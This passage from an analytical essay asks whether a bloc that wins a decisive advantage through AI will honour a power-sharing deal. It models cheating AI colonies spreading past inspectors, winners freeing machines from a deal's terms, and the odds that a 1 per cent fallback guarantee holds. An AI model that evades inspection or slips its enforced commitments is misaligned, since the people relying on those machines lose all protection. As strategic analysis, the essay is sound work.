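All of these motives have to last until A has won and for as long as it rules. New leaders may not share them, and power may change the old leaders. Gauthier's argument also has a problem of its own, because it justifies trustworthiness by the better deals it brings, and a winner needs no more deals. Self-interest then gives A a reason to stop being trustworthy. A party that was already fully trustworthy would refuse to change, since dropping the disposition would be a way of breaking its word, but one that was only mostly trustworthy might let the disposition fade.

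Growth can also weaken a motive without anybody changing their mind. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. The same could happen among A's colonies. Suppose honest colonies leave B its share of what they could take, while cheats keep everything and risk a penalty. Cheats will spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that honest colonies give up, which is half a colony's resources under an even split and 1 per cent under a 1 per cent guarantee.

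If the inspectors come from the colonies themselves, detection becomes less likely as cheating spreads. Suppose inspectors at first catch 90 per cent of cheats and confiscate everything they have. Honesty then collapses once cheats hold more than about 44 per cent of A's resources under an even split, but only once they hold about 99 per cent under a 1 per cent guarantee. A promise to give away less is therefore easier to keep at the start, and it takes much more cheating to undermine it.

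Engineers might be able to give AI systems a motive to keep a compromise even after one side has won, since digital systems can preserve a goal more exactly than successive human governments can. But a winner that relies on such systems to keep its promises is no longer free to break them.

### What survives of the argument

The sceptic's conclusion follows from a narrower set of premises. A winner will break the deal if:

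- its people can act through machines that do not enforce the deal, or can free the machines they have from its terms
- they need nothing that a breach would cost them, and nobody can hurt them enough to deter one
- the gain from a breach, by the standards they hold at that time, outweighs the weight they then give to their word and to the loser's interests.

A bloc with a decisive advantage, by definition, needs nothing from the others and has nothing to fear from them, so the blocs can change that only by preventing anyone from gaining such an advantage. If they act early enough, they can change what A's machines will do. They can also change how much the deal requires of the winner.

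If Bloc A values every unit equally, it probably meets the last condition for the even split. B should then assume that A's motives will not protect B's half and that only the machines can. A 1 per cent guarantee and the ban on suffering minds require much less of A, so an ordinary sense of honour might be enough to protect them even if the machines failed.

The blocs could therefore add a second promise, that a winner that breaks the even split still owes the loser 1 per cent. Suppose the machines have a 50 per cent chance of enforcing both promises. If they fail, suppose the winner has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the even split anyway, and a 50 per cent chance of breaking it but honouring the smaller promise. B then has a 55 per cent chance of getting half and a 25 per cent chance of getting 1 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is its chance of losing nearly everything, which would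 be 45 per cent without the second promise.

The extra clause could make an even split less likely, because A's leaders could tell themselves they were behaving decently while they took the other 49 per cent. With logarithmic utility and these figures, B should still want the clause unless it lowers the chance of an even split by more than about 29 percentage points.
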